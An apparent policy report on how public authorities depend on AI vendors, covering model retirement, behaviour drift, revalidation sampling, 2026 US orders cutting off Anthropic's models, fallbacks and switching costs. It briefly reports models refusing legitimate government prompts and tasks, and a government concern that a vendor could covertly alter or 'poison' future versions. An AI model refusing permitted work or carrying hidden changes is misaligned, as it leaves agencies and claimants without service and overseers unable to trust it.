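Chen, Zaharia and Zou's *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023) drew wide attention to this subject, but the models it covered are no longer available. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) compared GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on 900 public test questions covering graduate-level knowledge, olympiad mathematics and following instructions. They put each question to each model 50 times, because a model can answer the same question differently from one run to the next. They counted a question as changed only if its success rate moved by at least 20 percentage points and chance could not explain the move. When they shuffled the version labels as a control, this method found no changes.

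Results changed on 12% to 24% of the questions, depending on the test and the pair of models. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the average score rose on all three tests, but the newer model did reliably worse on 5.0% of the knowledge questions, 6.0% of the mathematics questions and 8.3% of the instruction tasks. Xu and Wu chose tests on which the models were neither always right nor always wrong, so results on routine claims would probably change less.

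Part of the change was in formatting. From GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, the instruction-following score fell by 3.9 points under strict marking but by only 0.04 points when small differences in layout were allowed. An official reading a summary might not notice these differences, but a program that expects the model's answer in a fixed format might reject it.

Essay marking is closer to what an authority does, since the output is a mark with a pass line. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models mark 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, on its scale of 0 to 1,000. In all five pairs of older and newer models, the newer one was stricter or more lenient by more than chance would explain. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave 133 points fewer on average than Sonnet 4.5, while Amazon's Nova 2 Lite gave 125 points more than Nova Lite.

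Correlation with human marks, one of the usual checks, would have missed how strict each model was, because it measures whether essays come out in the right order and ignores how harsh the marker is. It was similar for all 12 models, between 0.47 and 0.56. Another common measure of agreement did change in four of the five pairs, so an exam board that watched it would have had some warning. Sunkavalli also lost access to Claude Sonnet 4, the model GOV.UK Chat had used, between the Portuguese essays and the English ones.

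A model's outputs can shift without an announced new version, though the clearest evidence concerns chat products. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) logged chatbots' political judgements every day for a month and found at least three shifts that lasted for days and coincided with identifiable events. Claude Opus 5 gave markedly more neutral responses on five days in the week before Anthropic released Opus 5.5. In *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026), Grok 4's website rated a piece of ethnonationalist pseudo-science anywhere from 10 to 92 in one round and steadily at 70 to 75 two weeks later, with no documented version change. The average rating through the programming interface, which a custom-built tool would use, didn't change. On this evidence, a tool like the benefits office's should be steadier than the general assistants on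 judges' and civil servants' desktops.

Even pinned versions may change slightly. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports a small manual test of Claude models in which code from Sonnet 4 passed every check one day and failed one the next. The paper presents this as a sign of an unannounced infrastructure change, but ordinary randomness could also explain a single failure.

Authorities would benefit from knowing in advance which cases a new model will get wrong. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) looked for warning signs of "negative flips", cases that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. They tested six updates between small open-weight models, each of which raised average accuracy. The new model's own confidence was the best predictor for multiple-choice questions, but it worked less well for harder mathematics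 and for code, and no signal worked everywhere. The signals also require access to the model's internal numbers, which customers of a closed model don't have.

### Testing the successor on the office's own claims

That leaves revalidation. The benefits office can take a random sample of past claims, run each one through both models and count how often the recommendations differ. The standard formula for the number of claims it needs, at 95% confidence, is

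n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / E²

where p is the share it expects to find and E is the margin of error it will accept. Suppose it expects the models to disagree on about 5% of claims and wants to know the rate to within one percentage point.

- 1.96² = 3.8416
- 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475
- 3.8416 × 0.0475 ≈ 0.1825
- 0.1825 / 0.01² ≈ 1,825 claims

Halving the margin of error to half a point would quadruple the required sample to about 7,300. The office would also need a full sample for each group it wanted to check separately, such as claimants with disabilities.

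The computing is cheap, and the staff time is manageable if the office chooses carefully what to measure. To measure the effect of switching, officials need only judge the claims on which the two models differ, about 91 of the 1,825, because switching changes nothing where they agree. At 30 minutes each, that is 46 hours, or about nine days of one official's claims time. Checking how accurate the models are takes much longer, about 913 hours, because someone has to decide all 1,825 claims by hand. Five officials could do it in 37 working days, during which the office would finish 100 fewer claims a day. The full check would just fit into a 60-day notice, which contains about 43 working days, but not into the 30-day overlap of a government cloud.

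Some of the disagreement between the old and new models will be noise, because the old model doesn't always agree with itself. The office should run the old model twice on the same claims and subtract the rate at which its answers differ, or run each case several times. Xu and Wu cite work on small open models in which a single run per question missed 42% of the questions whose results had really changed.

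A far smaller sample will detect a general shift in strictness. Sunkavalli found that re-marking 20 essays with both versions was enough to find four of the five shifts, while the smallest, 19 points, needed about 100. Correcting the scores using 100 human-marked essays reduced the average shift from 133 points to almost nothing, but at a pass mark of 600, one of the strictest models still wrongly passed or failed 26% of essays.

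All of these comparisons need the old model's answers, so an office that routinely stores its outputs is much better placed than one that starts testing when the notice arrives. Contracts can also secure a period of access to both models, as *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) describes for American federal purchases.

Until the vendor shuts down the old model, the office could run both models and have officials decide the claims on which they disagree. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025), a study of medical predictions, recommends sending cases to human experts when equally good models conflict. If the models disagreed on 5% of claims, officials would decide 100 claims a day by hand. At an extra 15 minutes each, this would take up the claims time of five officials.

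### Like cases and old decisions

Administrative law in many countries expects an authority to treat like cases alike, or to have a reason when it doesn't. Suppose two people in identical circumstances claim a benefit, one before the vendor retires a model and one after, and the tool recommends an award for one and a refusal for the other. An authority may change its practice, but normally it decides to do so and can explain why. Here the only explanation is that the vendor retired the model. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) makes a related point about college admissions, that an outcome is difficult to justify on substantive grounds when it depends on which of several equally defensible models an institution uses.

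Officials also differ from one another, so claimants have always depended somewhat on who handled their case. Language models seem to differ more, at least in marking. On a set of English essays, Sunkavalli found that strictness varied 8 to 15 times as much among models as among trained human markers. A change of model also affects every case at once, which makes it more serious than one harsh official but easier to measure and correct than the habits of a hundred officials.

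If the replacement is more accurate, an authority shouldn't keep the old model for the sake of consistency, because it would be repeating errors it now knows about. It is harder to decide what to do for people who were wrongly refused last year because of the old model's recommendation. A careful revalidation will identify some of them, and the authority should then revisit those decisions.

Losing access to the old model matters more in some legal challenges than in others. A British tribunal hearing a benefits appeal decides the claim afresh on the evidence, so it does not need the model. A court reviewing whether a decision was lawful, however, examines how the authority reached it. In a discrimination case, an expert might want to rerun thousands of claims with one detail changed, such as the claimant's nationality, which is impossible if the model no longer runs.

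In *Prompts for Public-Sector LLMs Should Be Governed as Commons*, Mushkani (2026) proposes that public bodies log the prompt version, model identifier, input and output, so that people can trace a result to the set-up that produced it. This solves only part of the problem, because the log can't show what the model would have written about a claim if one fact had been different.

An authority might try to keep the old model available only for pending appeals. AWS warns that customers may lose access to a legacy model after 15 days without use, so the authority would have to keep sending it requests. For models launched before September 2026, the vendor may also raise the price in the final months. Even with the old model, an exact rerun is unlikely. Programmers used to make answers more repeatable by setting a model's "temperature", which controls how randomly it chooses words, to zero. Anthropic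 has removed that setting from the latest version of its interface, and the OpenAI models that Xu and Wu tested don't accept it.

### Why vendors retire models, and what they keep

Vendors have sensible reasons for retiring models. Anthropic does it to free capacity for new releases. OpenAI told customers in *Deprecation notice*, a post on its developer forum, that its 2026 shutdowns would improve reliability and simplify the choice of model. Microsoft names a replacement only 90 to 120 days ahead because an earlier choice might no longer be the best one when customers move. The replacement is often better, which also benefits claimants.

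Anthropic acknowledges that retiring a model has downsides, including forcing users who value it to switch and cutting off access for researchers who want to compare models over time. It has committed to preserving the weights of its retired models for the long term and hopes to make past models publicly available again, but has given no date. This commitment makes it technically possible to rerun a retired model later, but does not give a claimant or a court the right to a rerun.

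Some customers can pay for longer access to a retiring model. OpenAI may provide dedicated capacity after a shutdown date, and AWS lets customers make private arrangements with the model's maker. A national tax agency is more likely to get such a deal than a town council. An authority that runs a downloaded open-weight model can keep using its copy without one.

The successor can also come late. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. This shouldn't leave any authority without a model soon, because the replacements Anthropic currently recommends are already on sale and it plans no retirement of its newest models before September 2027. The pause is more awkward for an authority that had hoped to skip a generation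 and revalidate only once, on a model Anthropic hasn't released yet. An authority waiting on Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, could get Anthropic's 60-day notice at any time, because that model passed its earliest possible retirement date in October 2026.

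## Who can cut off access, and what happened in 2026 when they did?

When a vendor retires a model, it gives a date and usually recommends a successor. Customers get less warning when they lose a model in other ways. In 2026, two US government orders cut off users of Anthropic's models. The February order covered federal agencies and Pentagon contractors, and the June order led Anthropic to switch off two models for all its customers.

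### Who can stop a model

Vendors can suspend accounts as well as retire model versions, and OpenAI's standard terms allow suspension without warning in some cases. A model can also refuse requests while it remains available. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Presumably some questions about dangerous diseases resembled misuse. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem.

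The vendor's government can forbid the vendor to supply a model, and the buyer's government can forbid its agencies to use it. When a British agency buys from an American company, either government can cut off access, whereas an American agency buying from the same company depends on only one government.

A court can order a vendor to stop offering a model, for example because it infringes someone's rights, or overturn a government's ban on one. A data centre or gateway can fail, though usually for hours rather than weeks. If a vendor went bankrupt, whoever took over its affairs would decide which services to keep running. The weights would be among the assets for sale, and customers of a closed model would have no copy of their own.

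| Who or what stops the model | Likely warning | What stops with it |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor, by retiring a version | Mostly two to six months | That version |
| The vendor, by suspending an account | Sometimes none | All of the vendor's models |
| The vendor's government | None in June 2026 | Whatever the order covers, possibly several vendors |
| The buyer's own executive | None for many agencies in February 2026 | All of the banned vendor's models |
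| A court | Usually weeks or months of litigation | Whatever the order covers |
| A technical failure | None | Everything on the same cloud or gateway |
| The vendor's insolvency | Perhaps months of visible trouble | All of the vendor's models |

The warning times for courts and insolvency are rough guesses.

### The dispute over "any lawful use"

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon had its own version, Claude Gov, with fewer restrictions than the commercial one. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. In August the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the whole federal government, arranged for Anthropic to supply all three branches.

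That autumn the Pentagon wanted to add Claude to GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform, and asked Anthropic to remove its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 9 January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered Pentagon officials to put an "any lawful use" provision in every AI contract.

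The Pentagon argued that the government, within the law, decides how the military works, and that no supplier should have a veto. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, wrote that the company had asked for an approval role in operations. He later explained that at a meeting in December its leaders had told the Pentagon to call them in real time if it needed an exception to a limit. He also warned that a vendor that disapproved of an operation might change the model's behaviour.

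Anthropic's case was mainly about what its model could safely do. It did not think Claude was reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where mistakes could be grave. It also thought that Claude, if used for surveillance, might collect more information about Americans than the user intended, and that existing law had not anticipated what AI makes possible. Dario Amodei accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and offered to help it move to another vendor if the two sides couldn't agree. The limits were only contractual, since Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used the model and had no technical way to enforce them.

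On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused on the 26th.

At 3:47 p.m. on Friday 27 February, President Trump directed every federal agency in a social media post to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but agencies "like the Department of War" would have six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and told every company that does business with the military to end all commercial activity with Anthropic.

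### Five weeks without Claude

The same day, GSA suspended Anthropic's models on USAi, the platform through which it offers AI to other agencies, and said it was removing the company from its main purchasing catalogue. The State Department told staff in internal messages to cancel everything with Anthropic as soon as possible, and moved its chatbot to OpenAI. The health department announced that it would disable its Claude service, and on Monday 2 March it told employees to work out what depended on Claude and to look for alternatives. That was sensible, but it is better for an authority to know its dependencies and alternatives before it loses a model.

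The Treasury, which includes the IRS, announced on 2 March that it was ending all use of Anthropic's products, and its staff had lost access by the end of that week. The VA suspended access to Claude on 3 March pending further guidance. Several civilian agencies lost Claude within hours or days, while the Pentagon, whose leaders had called Anthropic a threat, kept it for months.

Afterwards, officials and companies mostly described disrupted office work. One of Anthropic's partners switched to a competing model to keep serving the Food and Drug Administration, and trade associations told the court about terminated contracts and frozen partnerships. A large effect on taxpayers or benefit claimants would have been surprising, since the 2025 federal inventory named Claude in only 25 of its 3,611 entries. But agencies can report general assistants in bulk, so the inventory doesn't rule out smaller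 effects on people whose letters and claims officials handled with Claude's help.

Anthropic sued, and on 26 March Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco blocked the orders while the case continued. In the court's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), she wrote that everyone, including Anthropic, agreed that the Pentagon could stop using Claude and switch to a vendor that accepted its terms. The case was about whether the government broke the law when it went further. She did not decide whether a company or the military should determine which uses are safe. The accompanying *Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026) restored agencies' position from before the President's post and took effect after seven days.

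On 3 April, 35 days after removing Claude, GSA announced that it was restoring the model to its chat tool, its services for other agencies and its catalogue. In September GSA was still offering Claude to agencies at $1 per user and had just extended the deal to 31 October, according to Will (2026), in *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month*.

### Two courts, two laws

The Pentagon had sent Anthropic two letters, each relying on a different law about supply chain risks. Anthropic therefore had to fight in two courts, which reached opposite results.

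Judge Lin dealt with the older law, which covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had violated the constitutional protection of free speech by punishing the company for criticising it in public, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that openly refusing to sell on certain terms did not make Anthropic a saboteur. She thought the government's conduct was hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage, because Hegseth had threatened to force Anthropic to keep supplying the model, and the day after the formal designation Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close".

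The civilian agencies argued that they had only been doing "internal IT housekeeping" by choosing among optional AI models. The judge rejected this argument for the Treasury, the State Department, GSA and five others, because they had stated that they were carrying out the President's instruction. She ruled in favour of the health department and the VA on that point, because the record didn't show that their steps were final decisions.

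The ruling protects a vendor from retaliation, but it doesn't give an agency or its claimants any right to keep using a model. Agencies can still lawfully end their contracts with Anthropic.

The other case went to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, because Congress gave that court sole authority to hear challenges under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. On 8 April the court refused to suspend the Pentagon's designation. It weighed the financial harm to one company against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one.

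Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the 2018 law does not require a bad motive. The law covers the risk that any person may "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function. The majority read "manipulate" as skilfully arranging or controlling and "deny" as declining to allow (CCIA, *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities*, 2026). On that reading, a company that builds limits into its model fits the definition even if its intentions are good. The majority also noted that such limits had more than once stopped Claude from doing tasks government users requested (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026). On free speech, it found that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's views on regulation.

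Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought that verbs such as "sabotage" in the same list show that Congress meant deliberate and deceptive acts, which would not include a company openly enforcing a restriction in its contract. She warned that the next vendor would have to accept the government's terms or risk the same label, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, agrees with her and thinks the decision leaves contractors less certain of their position. The 2018 law applies beyond the military, so its meaning also matters to suppliers of tax and welfare agencies.

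The two courts differed less on the technical facts. Neither side in Judge Lin's case disputed that Anthropic cannot reach, alter or shut down a copy of Claude already running on Pentagon systems. The government first warned of a shutdown mid-operation, but later relied on the risk that Anthropic might "poison" a future version. The D.C. Circuit majority held that control over future versions was enough, reasoning that the Pentagon needs new versions to keep up and that Anthropic shapes each one through training.

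Every customer of a closed model depends on its vendor in this way. Judge Lin answered that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before they use it. Testing would probably catch new refusals, since the CDC's staff noticed theirs in ordinary use, but it would be much less likely to catch a change the vendor had hidden. Any vendor could hide one, though, and the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

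On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic still stands under one of the two laws, though it failed under the other.

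### How hard it was to remove

The Pentagon moved its deadline for removing Anthropic's products twice. Hegseth's announcement implied a deadline of 27 August. On 6 March the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, ordered every part of it to remove the products within 180 days, by 2 September. On 2 April, a week after the injunction, she issued a nearly identical memo that restarted the 180 days, moving the deadline to 29 September. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) identified one key difference: the second memo no longer called Anthropic an unacceptable supply chain risk. The injunction left the Pentagon free to change vendors for lawful reasons.

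The order also spread slowly. The Air Force issued its own version on 21 May, and on 9 July its research laboratory asked contractors to report every use of Anthropic's products by 1 August. Breaking Defense points out that this was hard even for willing companies, because software firms build on one another's products and a user may not know that an application relies on Claude. A welfare agency that bought its tools through integrators would have the same problem.

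People who worked with Claude in the Pentagon expected replacing it to be slow and expensive. Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026), a Reuters report from March, described staff who had gone back to tools such as Microsoft Excel to search large datasets, a task Claude had handled. Palantir's Maven, a military intelligence and targeting platform, used prompts and workflows built with Anthropic's coding tool, and Palantir would have to rebuild parts of the software. Joe Saunders, who runs a government contractor, said that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. Some staff were delaying the work on purpose, and one federal agency's chief information officer planned to do the same, betting that the two sides would settle.

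The Pentagon moved faster than that. By 10 September, according to Michael, about 90% of the classified work had left Anthropic's models, and Maven had moved months earlier. He told reporters that Maven users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better, as Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. Michael had argued for the ban, so he had reason to describe its results favourably, and the anonymous users quoted in March had reason to defend a tool they liked. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could match four hours on government systems, but mainly blamed GenAI.mil's lack of agents and programming access.

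The Pentagon also had an enormous budget and eager suppliers, which a benefits office lacks. OpenAI announced a deal for the classified networks within hours of the designation, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* Even so, the department needed more than six months, and Michael called relying on a single model a mistake, whatever one thought of the dispute.

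### Eighteen days without Fable 5

The second order, an export-control directive, arrived at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June 2026. It required Anthropic to suspend access to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for any foreign national inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company switched both models off for all its customers that evening.

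On its face, the directive did not require Anthropic to shut off the models for everyone, since Americans could still have used them. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes the shutdown as necessary to ensure compliance. The company presumably had no reliable way to sort its users by nationality at short notice. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig later advised AI companies and their customers to consider whether they need nationality checks. An authority with foreign staff or contractors would have to answer the same question about its own workforce.

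The government's reasons are known mainly from Anthropic, which is a party to the dispute. The directive cited national security and gave no details. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. That is a reasonable concern, because failed safeguards can let attackers use a capable model, and an order that waits for a full inquiry may come too late. Anthropic answered that the weakness was narrow, that other public models could already do what it allowed, and that nobody had shown any harm from it. It agreed that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in statute.

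The government lifted the controls on 30 June. MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) cites Anthropic's statement that the directive had followed a report by researchers at Amazon, which also resells Claude. Fable 5 was to return gradually. Anthropic had clearance to release Mythos 5 to American organisations, and it said it would work with the government on access for other partners at home and abroad. Foreign customers who had been using Mythos 5 therefore could not count on regaining access as soon as Americans did.

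Services that ran on Anthropic's older models were unaffected. A tool pinned to Claude Sonnet 4, as GOV.UK Chat was in its 2025 test, would have kept working. But Anthropic was due to stop serving Sonnet 4 to its direct customers on Monday 15 June. The directive would have hurt a direct customer that was switching from Sonnet 4 to Fable 5, because it would have lost the new model on Friday evening and the old one on Monday.

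Anthropic's statement does not mention public bodies or estimate how many customers had built something on the two models. An office that had moved its claims work to Fable 5 would have been without the model for at least 12 working days.

### Five weeks in the benefits office

An interruption like the American one could create a backlog at the invented benefits office. Suppose its government bans the vendor on a Friday afternoon and a court restores access five weeks later. Without the tool, the office's 100 officials decide 1,000 claims a day while 2,000 arrive, so the backlog grows by 1,000 claims a day and reaches 25,000 over the five weeks' 25 working days.

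The backlog then stays, because even with the tool the officials only keep pace with new claims. Clearing the old claims at 15 minutes each takes

- 25,000 × 0.25 hours = 6,250 hours
- 6,250 / 5 hours a day = 1,250 working days for one official

Ten extra fully trained officials would need 125 working days, or just under six months, to clear the backlog, so a five-week ban that began in early spring would still be delaying some claimants in the autumn, long after the vendor and the government had settled their dispute.

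If the office had a second model ready, officials would need 20 minutes a claim instead of 15 because they know it less well. They would decide 1,500 claims a day, and the backlog after five weeks would be 12,500. That is still bad, but half as large as it would be without the second model. The second model could also become the main one if the ban turned out to be permanent.

### What a fallback needs

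A second model helps only if the authority has already tested it. The invented office would need about 1,825 past claims to estimate how often the two models disagree. It could collect them in about nine weeks by sending 2% of each day's claims, or 40, through both models. If the models disagreed on 5% of these claims, officials would have two disagreements a day to judge by hand, which would take about an hour. The office would have to repeat the comparison whenever either model changed.

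Besides testing, the second model needs security clearance, a signed contract and prompts written for it. Saunders's estimate of 12 to 18 months for military certification is an extreme case, but any approval that an authority starts on the day of a ban comes too late. The office in the example buys from an integrator and has no contract with the vendor, so it would have to require the integrator to keep a second model working and to demonstrate the switch now and then. It would also need to ask the integrator which models the product uses, a question that some of the Pentagon's contractors were answering for the first time in July.

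The two models should reach the office by different routes. If both come through the same cloud account, an outage there or a dispute with the cloud company stops both.

Staff are the part of a fallback that no vendor or foreign government can withdraw. The office can't keep 100 spare officials for a ban that may never come, but it can make sure its existing officials are still able to decide claims without a model's recommendation. Deciding 100 claims a day entirely by hand would take the full working time of five officials, or 5% of the workforce. That is a lot of staff time, and some managers would refuse to commit it. But it would keep staff in practice and give the office a steady supply of decisions that no model had influenced, which it could use to check both models.

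Staff working by hand would still decide only half of the claims that arrive, so the office must be allowed to miss deadlines. Laws often set a time limit for benefit decisions, and a supplier's failure might not excuse a late one. A legislature could pass a rule in advance that lets the authority extend ordinary deadlines when a listed system is down, make provisional payments and correct them later, and decide the claims of people with no other income first. Without such a rule, officials have a strong incentive to accept whatever an unfamiliar model recommends, because a wrong refusal is harder to see than a missed deadline.

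President Trump's post gave agencies "like" the Pentagon six months without explaining which others qualified, so some agencies switched off Claude that afternoon and others stalled. One chief information officer planned to wait for a settlement, which may have served the agency well but meant quietly resisting an instruction. Another official said staff were complying because nobody wanted to end a career over it. A written rule could let an authority keep using a banned model until its fallback is running, up to a fixed time limit and except in real security emergencies. This would protect the service without asking officials to risk their careers.

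### Why two vendors can fail together

British departments can switch between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models in the Humphrey tools. This protects them if one company raises its price, has an outage or has a dispute with the US government, but not if that government restricts all three. Anthropic argued in June that the standard behind the directive would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if the government applied it to every frontier company. Anthropic had an interest in making the order look extreme, but a directive about foreign nationals can cover any number of American models, and most of a British authority's staff are foreign nationals under American law.

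Some invented probabilities show how much this matters. Suppose that in any year each vendor has a 4% chance of a long interruption of its own, and each vendor's government has a 2% chance of stopping all its companies' closed models abroad. Suppose too that these events are independent. An authority with two vendors loses both in the same year with probability

- two vendors in one country: 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.04² ≈ 0.022, or 2.2%
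- two vendors in different countries: (1 − 0.96 × 0.98)² ≈ 0.0035, or 0.35%

The pair in one country is about six times as likely to fail together. The true gap would be wider, because two separate interruptions in a year might not overlap. Almost all of the same-country pair's risk comes from the single shared order, so making either company more reliable would barely change the 2.2%.

Neither event in 2026 stopped more than one vendor. In February OpenAI stepped in for Anthropic, and in June other American companies' models stayed on sale. An authority with a tested second model from another American company could have switched to it both times, so such a fallback is worth having, even though both vendors could still be cut off at once. To remove that risk, the authority would need a vendor in another country or an open-weight model on its own machines, and either might be weaker than the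 model it replaces.

An American agency can't escape its own government by buying abroad, and it could also lose several vendors at once if they have similar usage policies, because a government that objects to one policy may soon object to the others. Scientific American reports that OpenAI first accepted the Pentagon's demand for flexibility, then hurriedly added limits on surveillance like those Anthropic had wanted, after a backlash from its staff and the public. The Pentagon still kept OpenAI as a supplier, so a dispute over terms need not end in a ban. But under the D.C. Circuit's reading of the 2018 law, the government could have used the same label against OpenAI.

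## Why is it hard to change vendors?

An authority may also want to leave a vendor that still supplies it, because a rival is cheaper or has a better model. Economists call the expense of moving a switching cost. In their research survey *Coordination and Lock-In*, Farrell and Klemperer (2006) apply the idea to any product that a buyer purchases repeatedly and would find costly to get from another seller. They add that high switching costs lock buyers in, though seldom completely.

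### What lock-in does to a price

Suppose the benefits office in the example plans to replace its whole claims system in two years. For those two years, a rival integrator offers an equally good tool, built on another vendor's model, at £1.4 million a year. Switching would cost a one-time £1.5 million on top of that. These figures are not discounted, so later payments count as much as immediate ones.

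- moving: £1.5m + 2 × £1.4m = £4.3m
- staying: 2 × the present supplier's yearly price

The two totals are equal when the present supplier charges £2.15 million a year, so it can charge up to £0.75 million a year more than the rival before switching would save money. This maximum premium equals the switching cost divided by the years remaining. With four years left, it would be £0.375 million a year.

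Discounting would raise the limit slightly, because the office pays to move now and gets the savings later. Annual budgets could matter more, because an office that can't find £1.5 million this year has to stay even when leaving would save money.

The supplier could also keep its price at £1.4 million and let its tool fall behind competing tools, until the difference in quality was worth £0.75 million a year to the office. A wrong refusal usually harms the claimant more than the office, so the office might accept a worse tool than its claimants would.

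Sellers know that locked-in customers will pay more later, so they compete hard for the first sale with discounts and free trials. In the simplest models that Farrell and Klemperer describe, these early savings fully offset the higher prices buyers pay later. For the benefits office, that would take a £1.5 million discount at the start. But they think competition usually works less well than this. Low early prices followed by high later ones, which they call "bargain-then-ripoff" pricing, distort how much people buy and whether they switch, and on balance they expect switching costs to raise prices. In government, a minister may also announce the early saving while the higher prices come out of a later year's budget.

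A seller can exploit existing customers most easily when it negotiates with each customer separately. If it has to charge everyone the same, a price high enough to exploit existing customers will put off new ones. Model vendors mostly publish a price per token (a fragment of text), which old and new customers both pay. An integrator that negotiates with the benefits office knows how dependent the office is, so the office probably has more to fear on price from the integrator than from the model vendor.

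### What the £1.5 million pays for

The split below is invented, like the total.

| Cost of moving | Amount |
|---|---|
| Connecting the new tool to case records and letters | £500,000 |
| Security approval | £300,000 |
| Slower work while officials learn the tool | £300,000 |
| Rewriting prompts and testing the results | £200,000 |
| Repeating the fine-tuning | £200,000 |

The connections between a tool and its AI model cost the most to replace when the tool uses a vendor's special features, such as OpenAI's Assistants API, because switching vendors means rewriting the code that depends on them.

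A prompt used for a year contains many small corrections for one model's tendencies, such as an instruction to include every date from a medical report in the summary. Another model may not need the instruction, or may follow it so literally that the summary becomes a list of dates. When the office changes models, it has to rewrite the prompt and then revalidate the tool on its past claims.

Fine-tuning means training a model further on the customer's own examples. With a closed model, the vendor keeps the resulting weights, so the authority can't take them to a competitor. It can use the same examples to train another model if the new vendor offers fine-tuning.

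The estimate for slower work assumes that officials need 20 minutes a claim instead of 15 for the first 60 working days. Five extra minutes on each of 2,000 claims a day adds about 167 hours a day, or 10,000 hours over the 60 days. At £30 an hour, that costs £300,000.

Security approval can take longer than any of the technical work. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) explains that an official must authorise an AI system before an American agency can deploy it. FedRAMP, a government-wide programme, also checks cloud services for federal use. GSA found that security, compliance and technical barriers made it hard for federal employees to adopt AI. In GovCIO's *USAi Platform Breaks Down Barriers to AI for Federal Workforce*, one supporter of USAi, GSA's shared platform, complained that chief information officers were "dragging their feet" even over ChatGPT and Copilot.

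Those officials had good reason to be careful, since a welfare agency's files contain some of the most sensitive information a government holds. But every check gives suppliers that have already passed it an advantage over rivals that have not, so faster checks help competition as well as adoption. GSA (2025) reported that FedRAMP was prioritizing chat assistants and expected to complete the first three approvals in January 2026.

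Buying a replacement also takes time. Senior leaders at the VA told GAO that a standard federal contract can take two years to award, including up to a year for approvals. At that pace, the benefits office would sign with the rival just as its two years ran out. Agencies can order faster through existing contracts, but officials at the federal disaster agency who did so couldn't require their vendor to test the tool after the award.

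To change vendors, an authority also needs staff who can judge whether a rival's product is better. VA officials working on automated support for benefits decisions told GAO that limited technical expertise made it hard to set criteria for choosing a vendor. This expertise matters more when the best product keeps changing. A senior GSA official compared today's AI market to the search engines of the early 2000s and warned agencies against committing to the next AltaVista, a search engine that Google overtook.

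### From almost free to pay-as-you-go

In 2025 the US General Services Administration's OneGov programme arranged for agencies to use leading AI products at introductory prices close to zero. Google charged each agency $0.47 for a year of Gemini, and OpenAI and Anthropic each charged $1. By May 2026 agencies had placed more than 120 orders, which made AI tools available to about 3.4 million people, according to FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026).

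GSA argued that agencies wanted to try new technology before committing to a long-term purchase. This is sensible, because a trial reduces the risk of getting locked into the wrong product. OpenAI told FedScoop that the programme had helped agencies understand how the tools could support their staff. Jessica Tillipman, who studies government procurement law at George Washington University, saw the low prices as a way to postpone the real costs. She thought agencies had little technical lock-in but that their staff had already formed habits around the tools. She predicted that the bargaining power agencies had during the trial "will not survive renewal".

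The offers began to run out in autumn 2026.

| Product | First offer | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | $1 per agency | 50% off token use from 1 October 2026 to the end of 2028 |
| Claude | $1 | 40% off token use, announced on 27 October 2026 |
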